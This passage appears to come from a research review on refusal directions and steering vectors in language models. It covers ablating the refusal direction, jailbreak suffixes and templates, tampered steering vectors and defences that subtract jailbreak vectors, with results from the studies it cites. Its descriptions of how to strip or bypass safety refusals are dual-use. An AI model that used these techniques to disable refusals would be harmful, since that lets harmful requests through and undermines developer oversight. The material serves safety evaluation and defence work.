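Llama-2's system prompt includes an instruction to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's short prompt does not. Arditi and colleagues suspect that removing the direction disables the refusals a model learned in training but leaves its ability to follow instructions intact. A Llama-2 model could then still withhold a harmful answer by following its system prompt. If they are right, the direction is necessary for trained refusals but not for every kind of refusal. The system prompt offers little protection in practice, because anyone who can remove the direction can also delete the prompt.

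"Sufficient" also needs a qualification. In the yoga example, adding the direction makes the model write a refusal with an invented reason, but this doesn't show that the model represents the request as harmful. Neither test shows that the direction is unique, since other directions may also produce refusals.

### One direction or several?

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for other directions. Adding such a direction should cause refusals, and removing it should stop them without changing answers to harmless requests. The method belongs to the output-optimisation family described earlier. The directions they found controlled refusal at least as well as the difference in means, and the average drop in TruthfulQA scores was about 40% smaller.

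They found whole regions of such directions. Each region is a cone, which contains every combination of a few basic directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ that uses no negative amounts:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

When two basic directions are at right angles, the cone is a quarter of a plane, and every direction in that quarter controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. The effect weakened as they added dimensions, and it weakened faster in small models than in large ones.

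A cone with several dimensions doesn't prove that there are several mechanisms. Two directions can be at right angles in one layer and still affect each other, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction also reduced how strongly the other appeared in later layers. They therefore set a stricter standard, under which two directions are independent only if removing either one leaves the other's cosine with the activations unchanged at every layer they check. Several directions approximately met this standard and still controlled refusal better than random ones, although each new direction had less effect than the last. In Gemma-2-2B, removing several together stopped more refusals than removing any one, as we would expect if they contribute separately.

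The search used the original refusal direction to generate its example answers, so every new direction was trained to reproduce the same behaviour. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be. Gradient descent might also find directions that the model never uses on real text. The researchers partly addressed this concern by training suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions. The suffixes suppressed it and produced harmful answers 36% of the time, so text alone can affect that direction.

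Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some kinds concerned crime or hate speech, while others concerned requests that were incomplete, needed abilities the model lacks, or assumed that it has a body. The directions for different kinds typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles.

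Adding the different directions still had much the same effect on how often the model refused. Joad and colleagues tested them on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. In Gemma-2-9B, the direction for crime made the model refuse every prompt in both groups. The direction for requests beyond the model's abilities made it refuse 98% of the harmful prompts and 97% of the harmless ones. The refusals differed in style. Some directions produced talk of law and safety, while others produced confusion or reminders that the model is not human.

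Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions all act as a single control for how often the model refuses. Some of the similarity in their effects comes from testing at strengths where the models refused nearly everything, since no direction can then do better than another. One exception is the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen-7B, which left the refusal rates almost unchanged, at 50% and 47%.

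Removing the directions revealed larger differences. Joad and colleagues measured the share of previously refused harmful prompts that a model no longer refused after the removal. Removing a direction derived from general safety prompts ended refusal for only 12.5% of these prompts in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama-3 and 1.8% in Gemma. Removing a direction averaged over all 11 categories ended it for 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%, respectively. Another single-category direction, derived from prompts that models refuse unnecessarily, reached 73.5% in Qwen but only 4.0% in Gemma.

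The mixed direction is still a single direction, so "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" (Arditi et al.) is right that one change can disable most refusals. The title is wrong if it means that refusal has only one direction, because the later studies found many. Those directions overlap enough that one well-chosen average affects most of them.

### Recognising harm and refusing are different

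Zou and colleagues had already found evidence that models still recognise harmful requests when text jailbreaks work. In Vicuna-13B, an open-weight chat model, a harmfulness direction distinguished harmful from harmless instructions more than 90% of the time, both without a jailbreak and under two different ones. One of those jailbreaks got past the model's refusals in the vast majority of cases. This seems to conflict with the finding that a suffix suppresses the refusal direction, unless recognising harm and refusing are separate.

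Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. They examined the models at two points in the prompt, the last token of the user's request and the last of the markers that follow it. When the models handle requests correctly, they refuse the harmful ones and accept the harmless ones, so these cases can't separate harmfulness from refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the models' mistakes.

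| Request | Activation at the end of the request resembles | Activation at the end of the prompt resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answers | Harmful requests it refuses | Harmless requests it answers |
| Harmless, but the model refuses | Harmless requests it answers | Harmful requests it refuses |

Activations at the end of the request mostly reflect whether it is harmful, while those a few tokens later mostly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. Taking a difference in means at each point gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, and the average cosine similarity between them is only about 0.1 in Llama-2. For comparison, the activations of refused requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those of accepted requests had −0.14.

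Adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals up to 94% of the time and the refusal direction up to 100%. To tell their effects apart, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model was supposed to answer "Certainly" or "No", so recognising harm would lead to something other than a refusal.

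For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the correct reply is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed many of these replies to "Certainly", as if the request had become dangerous, while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

This is good evidence that the two directions do different things, but it is less conclusive about whether the refusal direction affects the model's assessment of harm at all. "No" is also a natural way to refuse, so the experiment shows which effect is larger, but a strong push towards refusing could hide a smaller push towards judging a request harmful.

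The distinction between the harmfulness and refusal signals helps explain how different jailbreaks work. Zhao and colleagues found that optimised suffixes and ready-made jailbreak templates generally weakened the refusal signal, but the activations often still marked the request as harmful. Persuasive rewording sometimes also made the activations mark the request as harmless. A model can therefore comply either because its activations mark a harmful request as harmless or because marking it as harmful no longer leads to a refusal.

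Fine-tuning had a similar effect to the suffixes. Zhao and colleagues trained the models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models then accepted new harmful requests too, but the harmfulness signal hardly changed, which means they had not lost the ability to recognise harm. The refusal representation also changed little, so the fine-tuning may have mainly affected how the models use these signals.

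### Training refusals that are harder to remove

Developers don't intend to concentrate refusal along one direction, but it happens anyway. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) attributes this partly to the repetitive way refusals begin. Many training examples start with the same word, such as the "I" in "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". Each example pushes the model's activations towards producing that word, so thousands of different harmful requests push them in much the same direction.

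Labunets measures this with stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that a set of vectors effectively uses. If $f_k$ is the share of refusals that start with token $k$, the stable rank of the set of first tokens is

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

If every refusal starts with "I", the stable rank is 1. With 16 equally common openings, it is 16. If half of the refusals start with "I", it is 2, however varied the other openings are. This formula covers only the first tokens the model learns to produce. In practice, the activations behind the model's refusals had stable ranks of only about 1 to 3.

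To test whether more varied refusals are harder to remove, Labunets fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The versions differed in how many openings the refusals used, from 1 to 16. Because some versions learned faster than others, Labunets compared them when each first refused at least 60% of the questions. With more openings, the activations spread over more directions, and removing a single direction eliminated fewer refusals.

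Developers could easily make this change, since it affects only the wording of the refusals. But Labunets tested it in one model with a billion parameters, on small sets of prompts, and only with supervised training on written refusals. Most developers also use reinforcement learning, which the theory does not cover. Labunets also did not test removing several directions at once, which is the obvious response to a defence that spreads refusal out. Wollschläger and colleagues had already found this more effective than removing one. Labunets considers varied wording unlikely to be a complete defence.

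These studies removed a refusal direction only from models without the safe-completion training described earlier. That training should produce fewer stock refusals. If Labunets is right about why refusal is concentrated, the training may also make it less concentrated, but none of these studies tested that prediction.

### Who could use such a vector?

Adding a vector or removing a direction requires access to the model's weights or activations, which users of a commercial chat service lack. An attacker targeting a closed model would have to work for the company or have stolen the weights. Customers would also have this access if a provider let them supply their own vectors, which some serving software allows.

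People with a model's weights can also undo its safety training by fine-tuning it on a modest number of examples, as researchers knew before anyone had described the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues therefore argue that their method lowers the barrier only slightly and does not substantially change the risk of releasing a model's weights. But the method is simpler and cheaper than fine-tuning. It needs no examples of harmful answers, and they estimate that the computation for a model with 70 billion parameters costs less than $5. It is safer for a developer deciding whether to publish a model to assume that someone will remove its refusals after release.

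## Can a vector trained for something harmless weaken safety?

A company that adds a control vector to its own model usually wants to change the model's style, such as by making its tone warmer or its formatting tidier. The happiness experiment suggests that even a change of tone could make a model stop refusing harmful requests. If ordinary vectors have the same side effect, customers can exploit it with ordinary prompts, because the company has already changed the activations.

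### Nine traits in six models

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested this on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters. Like Tan and colleagues, they made their vectors from multiple-choice questions, taking the difference in mean activations at the answer letter. The nine traits, none of them directly about refusing, included openness, flattery, self-awareness, a survival instinct and opposition to LGBTQ rights.

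Each steered model received 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, first as written and then inside two simple jailbreak templates. One template dictates how the answer must begin, and the other forbids the usual wording of a refusal. The steering coefficients ranged from −1.5 to 1.5. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was safe, harmful or incomprehensible. The attack success rate is the harmful share of the comprehensible answers, so a vector can't lower the rate just by garbling the text.

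Steering changed the attack success rate in every model. The change was usually less than 15 percentage points for requests as written, but often more than 30 points for requests inside the templates. The largest rise was 57 points and the largest fall was 50, compared with the unsteered model in the same setting.

The most striking example is Qwen2.5-14B, which gave harmful answers to 4% of the requests without steering, 42% when steered towards self-awareness, and 80% when that steering was combined with a simple jailbreak. The 42% is unusually high for requests without a jailbreak. In a later experiment on the same model, described below, three vectors including one for self-awareness raised the rate for such requests by only about 5 points on average, although a different judge scored the answers.

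Some vectors appeared to make the models safer, but at least part of this gain came from refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. In the Qwen models, the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights lowered the attack success rate but sharply raised false refusals, while the self-awareness vector reduced false refusals.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

A trait's meaning doesn't reliably predict how steering towards it will affect safety. Steering towards flattery or openness generally helped jailbreaks, as one might expect, but steering towards coordinating with other AI systems hindered them. Li and colleagues attribute these effects to the angle between each vector and the model's refusal direction. They found the refusal direction using Arditi and colleagues' method.

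Suppose a toy model refuses whenever the dot product of its activation with the refusal direction $r = (0, 1)$ is above 1. A harmful request produces the activation $(1, 2)$, so the model refuses it. Adding a vector for openness, $v = (0.8, -0.6)$, a unit vector whose cosine with $r$ is −0.6, changes the activation to $(1.8, 1.4)$, and the model still refuses. A jailbreak that lowers the second entry by 0.7 also fails on its own, because it leaves that entry at 1.3. Together, the vector and the jailbreak lower it to 0.7, and the model answers. Both reduce the same safety margin, which would explain why steering has a much larger effect when the request is disguised.

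By the same arithmetic, subtracting the openness vector should make the model refuse more. Li and colleagues did find that reversing a vector's sign roughly reversed its effect.

To test this explanation, they calculated how steeply the attack success rate rose with each vector's coefficient, then fitted a straight line relating this slope to the vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in slope between vectors that the line accounts for.

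| Model | Requests as written | Template dictating the opening | Template forbidding refusal wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Li and colleagues emphasise the middle column, where $R^2$ is at least 0.85 in every model except the smallest. In that setting, steering changed the smallest model's attack success rate by only 1.4 points on average, so there was almost no effect for the cosine to predict. The cosine predicted the effect in that model fairly well in the other two settings. Each $R^2$ value comes from only nine vectors, but the pattern recurs across models and settings.

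The line was also steeper in larger models. With the template that dictates the opening, raising the cosine by 0.1 lowered the slope by about 19 points per unit of coefficient in Qwen2.5-32B, compared with about 4 in Llama-2-7B. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to the overlap, but larger models would show the same trend even if they were no more sensitive, provided their vectors were longer. The cosine doesn't depend on a vector's length, and of two vectors with the same cosine, the longer one pushes the activation further along the refusal direction.

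### Removing the overlap

If the overlap does the damage, a developer could remove it from the vector before using it, with the same subtraction that the termination test applies to activations. When $r$ has length one, the corrected vector is

$$v' = v - (v \cdot r)\,r$$

In the toy model, $v \cdot r$ is −0.6, so $v' = (0.8, -0.6) + 0.6 \times (0, 1) = (0.8, 0)$. Adding $v'$ to the harmful request gives $(1.8, 2)$. With the jailbreak, the second entry falls to 1.3, and the model still refuses. If openness lies along the first entry, the correction doesn't change the vector's effect on openness.

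Removing the overlap restored much less in the real models. Averaged over the three settings, it shrank the changes in attack success rate by 11% in the smallest model and by 15 to 25% in the others. In Qwen2.5-14B, with the template that dictates the opening, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. These averages include both increases and decreases in attack success rate, so some of the reduction comes from vectors that had made the model safer and had a smaller effect once the overlap was removed.

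The cosine predicts most of the damage, but removing the overlap repairs little of it. A vector that opposes this refusal direction probably opposes related ones too, so the cosine can indicate the total damage even if this direction accounts for only part of it. Wollschläger and colleagues had already found several directions that control refusal. Li and colleagues add that later layers may turn the corrected push back into one that opposes refusal. The harmfulness direction found by Zhao and colleagues may also explain some of the remaining damage, because it is nearly at right angles to the refusal direction in Llama-2, and the correction would barely change the vector's component along it.

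Two of the same researchers then tried to learn which direction to remove. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, keep the formula above but replace $r$ with a direction $u$ found by gradient descent:

$$\min_{u}\; L_{\text{safety}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{trait}} \le \varepsilon, \quad L_{\text{false refusal}} \le 0$$

The first quantity measures how much steering reduces the probability that the model starts its answer to a harmful request with typical refusal words. $L_{\text{trait}}$ measures how much the corrected vector's effect on the model's predictions differs from the original vector's on prompts that bring out the trait. The last condition keeps refusal words from becoming more likely on harmless prompts.

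They tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness on harmful requests in seven forms: as written, inside three templates, and disguised by three kinds of automated attack not used in training. The table shows the attack success rate averaged over traits and forms, with the worst single combination in brackets.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
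| Original vectors | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

Removing the learned direction worked far better. In both Qwen models, the average fell below that of the unsteered model, so the corrected vectors must push the model towards refusing under attack. The corrected vectors also kept most of their intended effect, moving trait scores on average 105% as far as the original vectors did in Qwen2.5-7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen2.5-14B. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the rate of false refusals was at most 3.2 points above that of the unsteered model.

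The limits on the search were essential. When Li and Kasneci dropped both for Llama's corrigibility vector, false refusals rose by 50 points. The method also needs harmful prompts, jailbreak templates and a separate optimisation, so correcting a vector takes considerably more work than training it, which took a minute.

### Vectors for compliance and JSON

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, chose two vectors that a developer might deploy. The first makes a model less likely to refuse. They paired 100 harmless instructions with the openings of a refusal and of a helpful answer, and used PCA to find the direction between the two. The second makes a model answer in JSON, a data format that other software can read. It is the difference between the model's mean activations on requests with and without an instruction to use JSON.

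Both vectors had their intended effects in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. The compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1% in Gemma, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON answers from 61% to 74% in Llama-2.

Both vectors also made the models answer more of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, another public benchmark. The worst trade-off was in Llama-3, where the compliance vector reduced refusals of harmless requests from 2% to zero but raised harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%, with no jailbreak involved. Although it was trained only on harmless requests, the compliance vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed, so this increase is not surprising. The JSON vector is a better test of whether training for an unrelated aim can weaken safety, and it raised harmful answers in Llama-2 from zero to 11.5%.

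They then ran three automated attacks, CoP, PAIR and TAP, which rewrite a request repeatedly in response to the model's replies. The attacks had no access to the vector or the activations. In Llama-2, the attack success rates were:

| Attack | Requests tested | No steering | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77% | 95% | 88.75% |
| PAIR | 50 | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| TAP | 50 | 20% | 34% | 26% |

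The increases for JSON under PAIR and TAP amount to two and three extra requests, so they are weak evidence by themselves. The CoP result is much stronger evidence.

To explain the weakened refusals, Xiong and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of the steered and unsteered models. These differed most over the first few tokens of the answer, where a model usually either begins a refusal or starts to help. An answer that opens as a JSON object can't open with an apology, and each later token depends on the ones before it. Part of the damage may therefore come from the format itself, in which case a written instruction to use JSON might also weaken refusals.

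They also found that steering moved the activations of harmful prompts towards those of harmless ones. About 60% of the steered harmful prompts crossed to the harmless side on a two-dimensional map of one late layer's activations. Such maps distort distances, so the percentage is only suggestive. As a possible remedy, they mixed harmful prompts into the contrast data for the compliance vector, which reduced the damage in a preliminary test.

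### Random directions

Even a random vector can weaken refusals. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, added random directions to models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families and gave them the harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Harmful answers rose from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and the request. The judge counted incoherent answers as safe, so the figures don't include gibberish. Directions from a sparse autoencoder, including harmless-sounding ones such as "brand identity", raised the rate by 2 to 4 percentage points more than random ones did. The 2026 conference version lowers the range for random directions to 1–13% and describes the harm from autoencoder features as comparable to that from random directions.

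Overlap with a single refusal direction can't easily explain these results. Llama-3-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. Korznikov and colleagues also found that a feature that made the model comply with one harmful request often failed on another, even in the same category, and that the most damaging feature worked on fewer than half of the 100 requests. A vector that simply lowered a shared refusal signal should have worked more consistently.

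The added vector may weaken safety partly because it is so large. In the main tests, it was 1.5 or 2 times as long as the average activation. Adding a vector twice as long as the activation and at right angles to it makes the total $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, times as long. When the next layer rescales this total, everything in the original activation, including any refusal signal, shrinks to about 45% of its usual size. A large vector can therefore weaken refusal without pointing against it. But this shrinking doesn't explain why different vectors get the model to answer different harmful requests, so the direction must also matter in some more complicated way.

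Ordinary trait vectors may show a similar complication in Llama-3.1-8B. Li and Kasneci found that, with the template that forbids refusal wording, their original vectors raised the attack success rate by 37 points at a coefficient of 1.5 and by 13 points at −1.5. If a single direction explained the whole effect, reversing a vector should have reversed the change in attack success. However, these figures are averages over three traits, and the unsteered rate was already close to zero, so it could not fall much. One trait that weakened safety when subtracted could therefore raise the average even if subtracting the other two strengthened it.

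The studies' findings therefore conflict less than their explanations suggest. For trait vectors of moderate strength, overlap with the refusal direction is a good warning sign. But low overlap doesn't show that a vector is safe, because a vector can also weaken safety through other directions, by changing how answers begin, or by being too strong.

### Contrast data from strangers

All of these vectors came from harmless data or from no data at all. The vectors in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) came instead from a model fine-tuned on insecure code. But hobbyists and companies share contrast data and finished vectors, and someone can tamper with shared data so that the resulting vector weakens refusals while still producing the advertised trait.

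Removing the refusal component is a much better defence here. Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, tested this on tampered vectors for four language and formatting traits in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. On average, the removal closed 82% of the gap in attack success rate between the tampered and clean vectors. The share of harmless answers showing the intended trait changed by no more than 9 points.

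In Li and colleagues' audit, the same correction repaired at most a quarter of the damage. It probably worked better on this tampering because the tampering turned the vector against the refusal direction, which concentrated the damage exactly where the correction removes it. The side effects of ordinary trait vectors are more spread out.

Aidakhmetov and colleagues also considered a tamperer who knows that the user will reject any vector pointing too strongly against refusal. They tested this only for lowercase writing in Llama, where the tamperer regained at most 9% of the lost advantage, and they call the defence robust in that case. The tampering still targeted the direction the user was checking, so the result doesn't show how well the defence would work against damage along other directions.

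### Tests before deployment

Ordinary quality checks can miss this problem. In Li and colleagues' audit, steering Qwen2.5-14B towards self-awareness lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, only from 78.2% to 77.2%. Confirming that the vector produces its intended trait doesn't help either, because the tampered vectors did that too.

A developer should test the model on the same harmful requests with and without the vector. Some requests should be plain and others disguised with several kinds of jailbreak, because testing only plain requests can make a large loss of safety look small. Xiong and colleagues recommend treating a vector like a software patch and repeating the safety tests whenever the vector, its strength or its layer changes. If users can adjust the coefficient, the tests should cover both ends of the permitted range.

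The number of requests also matters. If none of 100 independent requests produces a harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Korznikov and colleagues' results are another reason to cover many subjects, since a vector may leave refusals intact on one request and break them on another.

The developer should also measure false refusals, using both everyday requests and harmless ones that contain alarming words. Comparing the vector with a random one of the same length would help identify the cause of any damage. If both weaken refusals equally, the steering is probably too strong, and the developer can first try a smaller coefficient. If only the trained vector weakens refusals, the developer can remove its refusal component or make new contrast data, but must then retest both safety and the intended trait.

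## Can adding or subtracting a vector stop jailbreaks?

Vogel argues on vgel.me that control vectors can defend against jailbreaks because a control vector is "everywhere, on every token, always". A jailbreak adds tokens that distract the model from its system prompt or counteract the prompt. A control vector isn't text, so no later text can distract the model from it.

A user can't delete the vector or tell the model to ignore it, but a jailbreak can still override it if the jailbreak's effect is larger. Attention carries information from the jailbreak's tokens to every later token, where it is added to the same running total as the vector.

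Suppose a toy model refuses whenever its activation's component along a refusal direction is above 1. A harmful request gives a component of 2, and a jailbreak lowers this to 0.5, so the model answers. A control vector that adds 1 brings the component back up to 1.5, and the model refuses again. A jailbreak that lowers the component by 2.5 still works despite the vector. The developer could add more than 1, but the vector also acts on harmless requests. If those normally have a component of 0, adding 1.5 makes the model refuse all of them. A constant vector therefore makes jailbreaks harder by a fixed amount, and false refusals limit how large that amount can be.

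### The car-dealership assistant

Vogel's evidence is a single exchange with Mistral-7B. People had talked a real car dealership's customer-service chatbot into writing computer programs, which gave Vogel the idea. Vogel instructed Mistral in a system prompt to act as a dealership assistant and refuse anything unrelated to cars. The user said they liked cars, asked what the seventh planet was and insisted the question was about cars. Without a vector, the model answered Saturn, which is both off topic and wrong. With a "car dealership" vector added, it replied that the seventh car in its inventory was a 2018 "Ford Must".

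The steered model stayed on the subject of cars but didn't refuse the request, as the system prompt required it to. It also invented a car, and a dealership might reasonably prefer a wrong answer about planets to a false statement about its stock. This result is unsurprising given the contrast data, which used two personas: an assistant interested only in cars and the dealership, and a random person who talks about anything. Neither persona declines a request, so the vector could capture an interest in cars but was unlikely to capture a rule about what to refuse.

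The request was also harmless, and the user's trick was weak. The exchange shows that a vector can outweigh one misleading sentence, but it doesn't come close to showing that jailbreaking a steered model is "incredibly difficult".

### Making Vicuna more sensitive to harm

Zou and colleagues had already run a larger test. As described earlier, they found a harmfulness direction in Vicuna-13B that still separated harmful from harmless requests under two jailbreaks. To find it, they paired 64 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public collection, with 64 harmless ones from conversations that users had shared online, then applied PCA to the differences.

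If the model still registers harm during a jailbreak, strengthening that signal might restore the refusal. The obvious method is to add the harmfulness vector $v$ to every activation, but this also makes harmless requests look more harmful. Zou and colleagues therefore tried a second operator, which amplifies whichever side the activation is already on:

$$h \leftarrow h + \operatorname{sign}(h^{\top} v)\, v$$

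The sign-dependent operator adds the vector if its dot product with the activation is positive and subtracts it if the dot product is negative. Suppose the vector has length one, and its dot product is 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one. Adding twice the vector to both gives 3 and 1, which puts the harmless request on the harmful side. The sign-dependent operator at the same strength gives 3 and −3, so the gap grows from 2 to 6.

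The operator also avoids a problem with PCA, which doesn't determine a vector's sign. Replacing $v$ with $-v$ reverses the sign of the dot product as well as the vector, so the two changes cancel. But the operator depends on zero being a sensible boundary for the dot product. If some constant part of the model's activations makes the dot product positive for every request, the operator reduces to plain addition.

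Zou and colleagues tested both methods on 500 new instructions, half of them harmful. One attack told the model how to begin its answer, and the other added an optimised suffix to the request. In each table cell, the first figure is the share of harmful requests that the model refused, and the second is the share of harmless requests that it followed.

| Steering | No attack | Dictated opening | Optimised suffix |
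|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% / 94% | 65% / 98% | 16% / 98% |
| Plain addition | 99% / 86% | 78% / 95% | 81% / 92% |
| Sign-dependent operator | 99% / 88% | 84% / 96% | 83% / 92% |

Both methods greatly reduced the success of the suffix, but they also lowered the share of harmless requests followed by six percentage points. The sign-dependent operator did better than plain addition against the dictated opening. Against the suffix it led by only two points, or about five requests out of 250, which is too small a difference to show that the more complicated operator is better against that attack.

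The first column matters a great deal because most users of a chat service aren't attacking it. The model already refused 99% of undisguised harmful requests, so steering could improve that rate very little, while false refusals rose from 6% to 12% or 14%. That would mean at least 600 more refusals per 10,000 ordinary requests. Whether the defence is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are and how much damage a successful one does.

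The experiment also lacks a comparison with a random vector, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the harmfulness direction. An optimised suffix depends on precise effects inside the model, and almost any disturbance might stop it from working.

### Subtracting the jailbreak

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, did include that comparison. They subtracted a "jailbreak vector" instead of adding harmfulness. The vector represents the change that a jailbreak makes to the model's activations. They collected 352 harmful prompts and 25 types of jailbreak, including role-play, unusual formatting rules, requests buried among innocent tasks, and optimised suffixes.

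Each contrast pair consists of the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak. For each type that worked well on a model, they averaged the differences between the two activations at the end of the user's turn:

$$v_j = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \big( h(\text{jailbreak}_j(x)) - h(x) \big)$$

Here $D$ is a set of harmful requests and $j$ is the type of jailbreak. A template can apply most jailbreaks automatically, so the pairs take little work to make. Ball and colleagues scaled all the vectors to the same length and subtracted them at every token, at one middle layer.

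They then tested each vector on 20 successful jailbreaks of each type, none of which they had used to build the vector. Because they chose only successful jailbreaks, the attack success rate without steering was 100%. The table shows the range of average success rates across the vectors for each model.

| Model | After subtracting a jailbreak vector | After subtracting a random vector |
|---|---|---|
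| Vicuna-13B | 0–13% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0–14% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0–0.4% | 61% |
| MPT-7B | 0–11% | 71% |

The averages include each vector's own type of jailbreak, but excluding it raises the highest average only to 15%. Even the vector made from nonsensical optimised suffixes stopped jailbreaks written in ordinary English. It stopped every example in all three models where Ball and colleagues could make it.

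A random vector, with no connection to jailbreaks, stopped between 29% and 43% of them, so a fall in the success rate from the 100% baseline to 60% would not be evidence that a vector had captured anything relevant. Random vectors also tended to stop jailbreaks in a less useful way. Most jailbreak vectors produced a direct refusal, but the random vector reduced the success rate of one type of jailbreak on Vicuna-13B to zero by making the model output only a line break.

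The same random-vector control helps interpret the Vicuna experiment by Zou and colleagues, in which plain addition stopped about 77% of otherwise successful suffix attacks. In Ball and colleagues' test, a random vector stopped 35% of otherwise successful suffix attacks on Vicuna-13B. The two experiments used different vectors and suffixes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that disturbing the model's activations could alone account for a substantial part of Zou and colleagues' result, though probably not all of it.

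With only 20 examples per type, the true success rate could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence) even if none of 20 independent attacks succeeds. The averages are more precise because they use 240 to 280 examples per vector, but they can hide jailbreak types that a vector stops poorly. In MPT-7B, attacks succeeded 9% of the time on average against a vector from a jailbreak that asks for an encyclopedia article, but 11 of the 20 jailbreaks that impose rules on style still succeeded.

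Testing only successful jailbreaks also cannot show whether steering makes other jailbreaks succeed. Korznikov and colleagues found that adding a vector can make a model answer requests it previously refused. A fair estimate of the overall benefit would therefore have to include jailbreaks that fail without steering.

### Newer models, other layers and lost accuracy

The 2026 conference version by Ball and colleagues adds three Llama models with stronger safety training and a more powerful jailbreak that combines a fictional scenario, orders not to refuse and an optimised suffix. A vector from this jailbreak reduced the average jailbreak success rate to zero in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B and to 16% in Llama-3.2-3B. With random vectors, the rates were 80%, 85% and 57%, respectively. Few jailbreaks worked on these models, so each average covers only 37 to 50 examples.

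The choice of layer mattered as much as it does for other control vectors. In Qwen1.5-14B, subtracting the vectors at layer 20 stopped nearly all the jailbreaks. At layer 4, 63% to 74% succeeded, hardly better than with a random vector. At layer 40, only 25% to 43% succeeded, partly because the model often repeated a single token.

Subtracting jailbreak vectors protected Qwen the most, but it also reduced Qwen's accuracy the most. Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 16 percentage points, compared with up to 5 points for the Llama models and up to 2.8 for the others. Ball and colleagues used one standard strength throughout and suggest that tuning it could reduce the loss. MMLU is a poor measure of false refusals, because its multiple-choice questions give a model little reason to refuse.

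Adding a jailbreak vector instead of subtracting it can cause harmful answers. When added to the activations of plain harmful requests, the vector made the first four models answer 27% to 93% of them harmfully, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector. Publishing a jailbreak vector for defence therefore also gives attackers a way to break the refusals of the same open-weight model.

These results suggest that the vectors capture something many jailbreaks share, though not necessarily a method of deception. The model refused the plain version of each request and usually answered the disguised one, so the pairs differ in whether the model is about to refuse as well as in wording. Subtracting the average difference may work by pushing the model back towards refusal. That would explain why a vector from one jailbreak works against another, but the model might then also refuse more harmless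 requests. To limit this risk, *JBShield* (2025) steers only after it detects a jailbreak, adding a vector for harmful content and subtracting one for jailbreaks.

### Do jailbreaks hide the harm?

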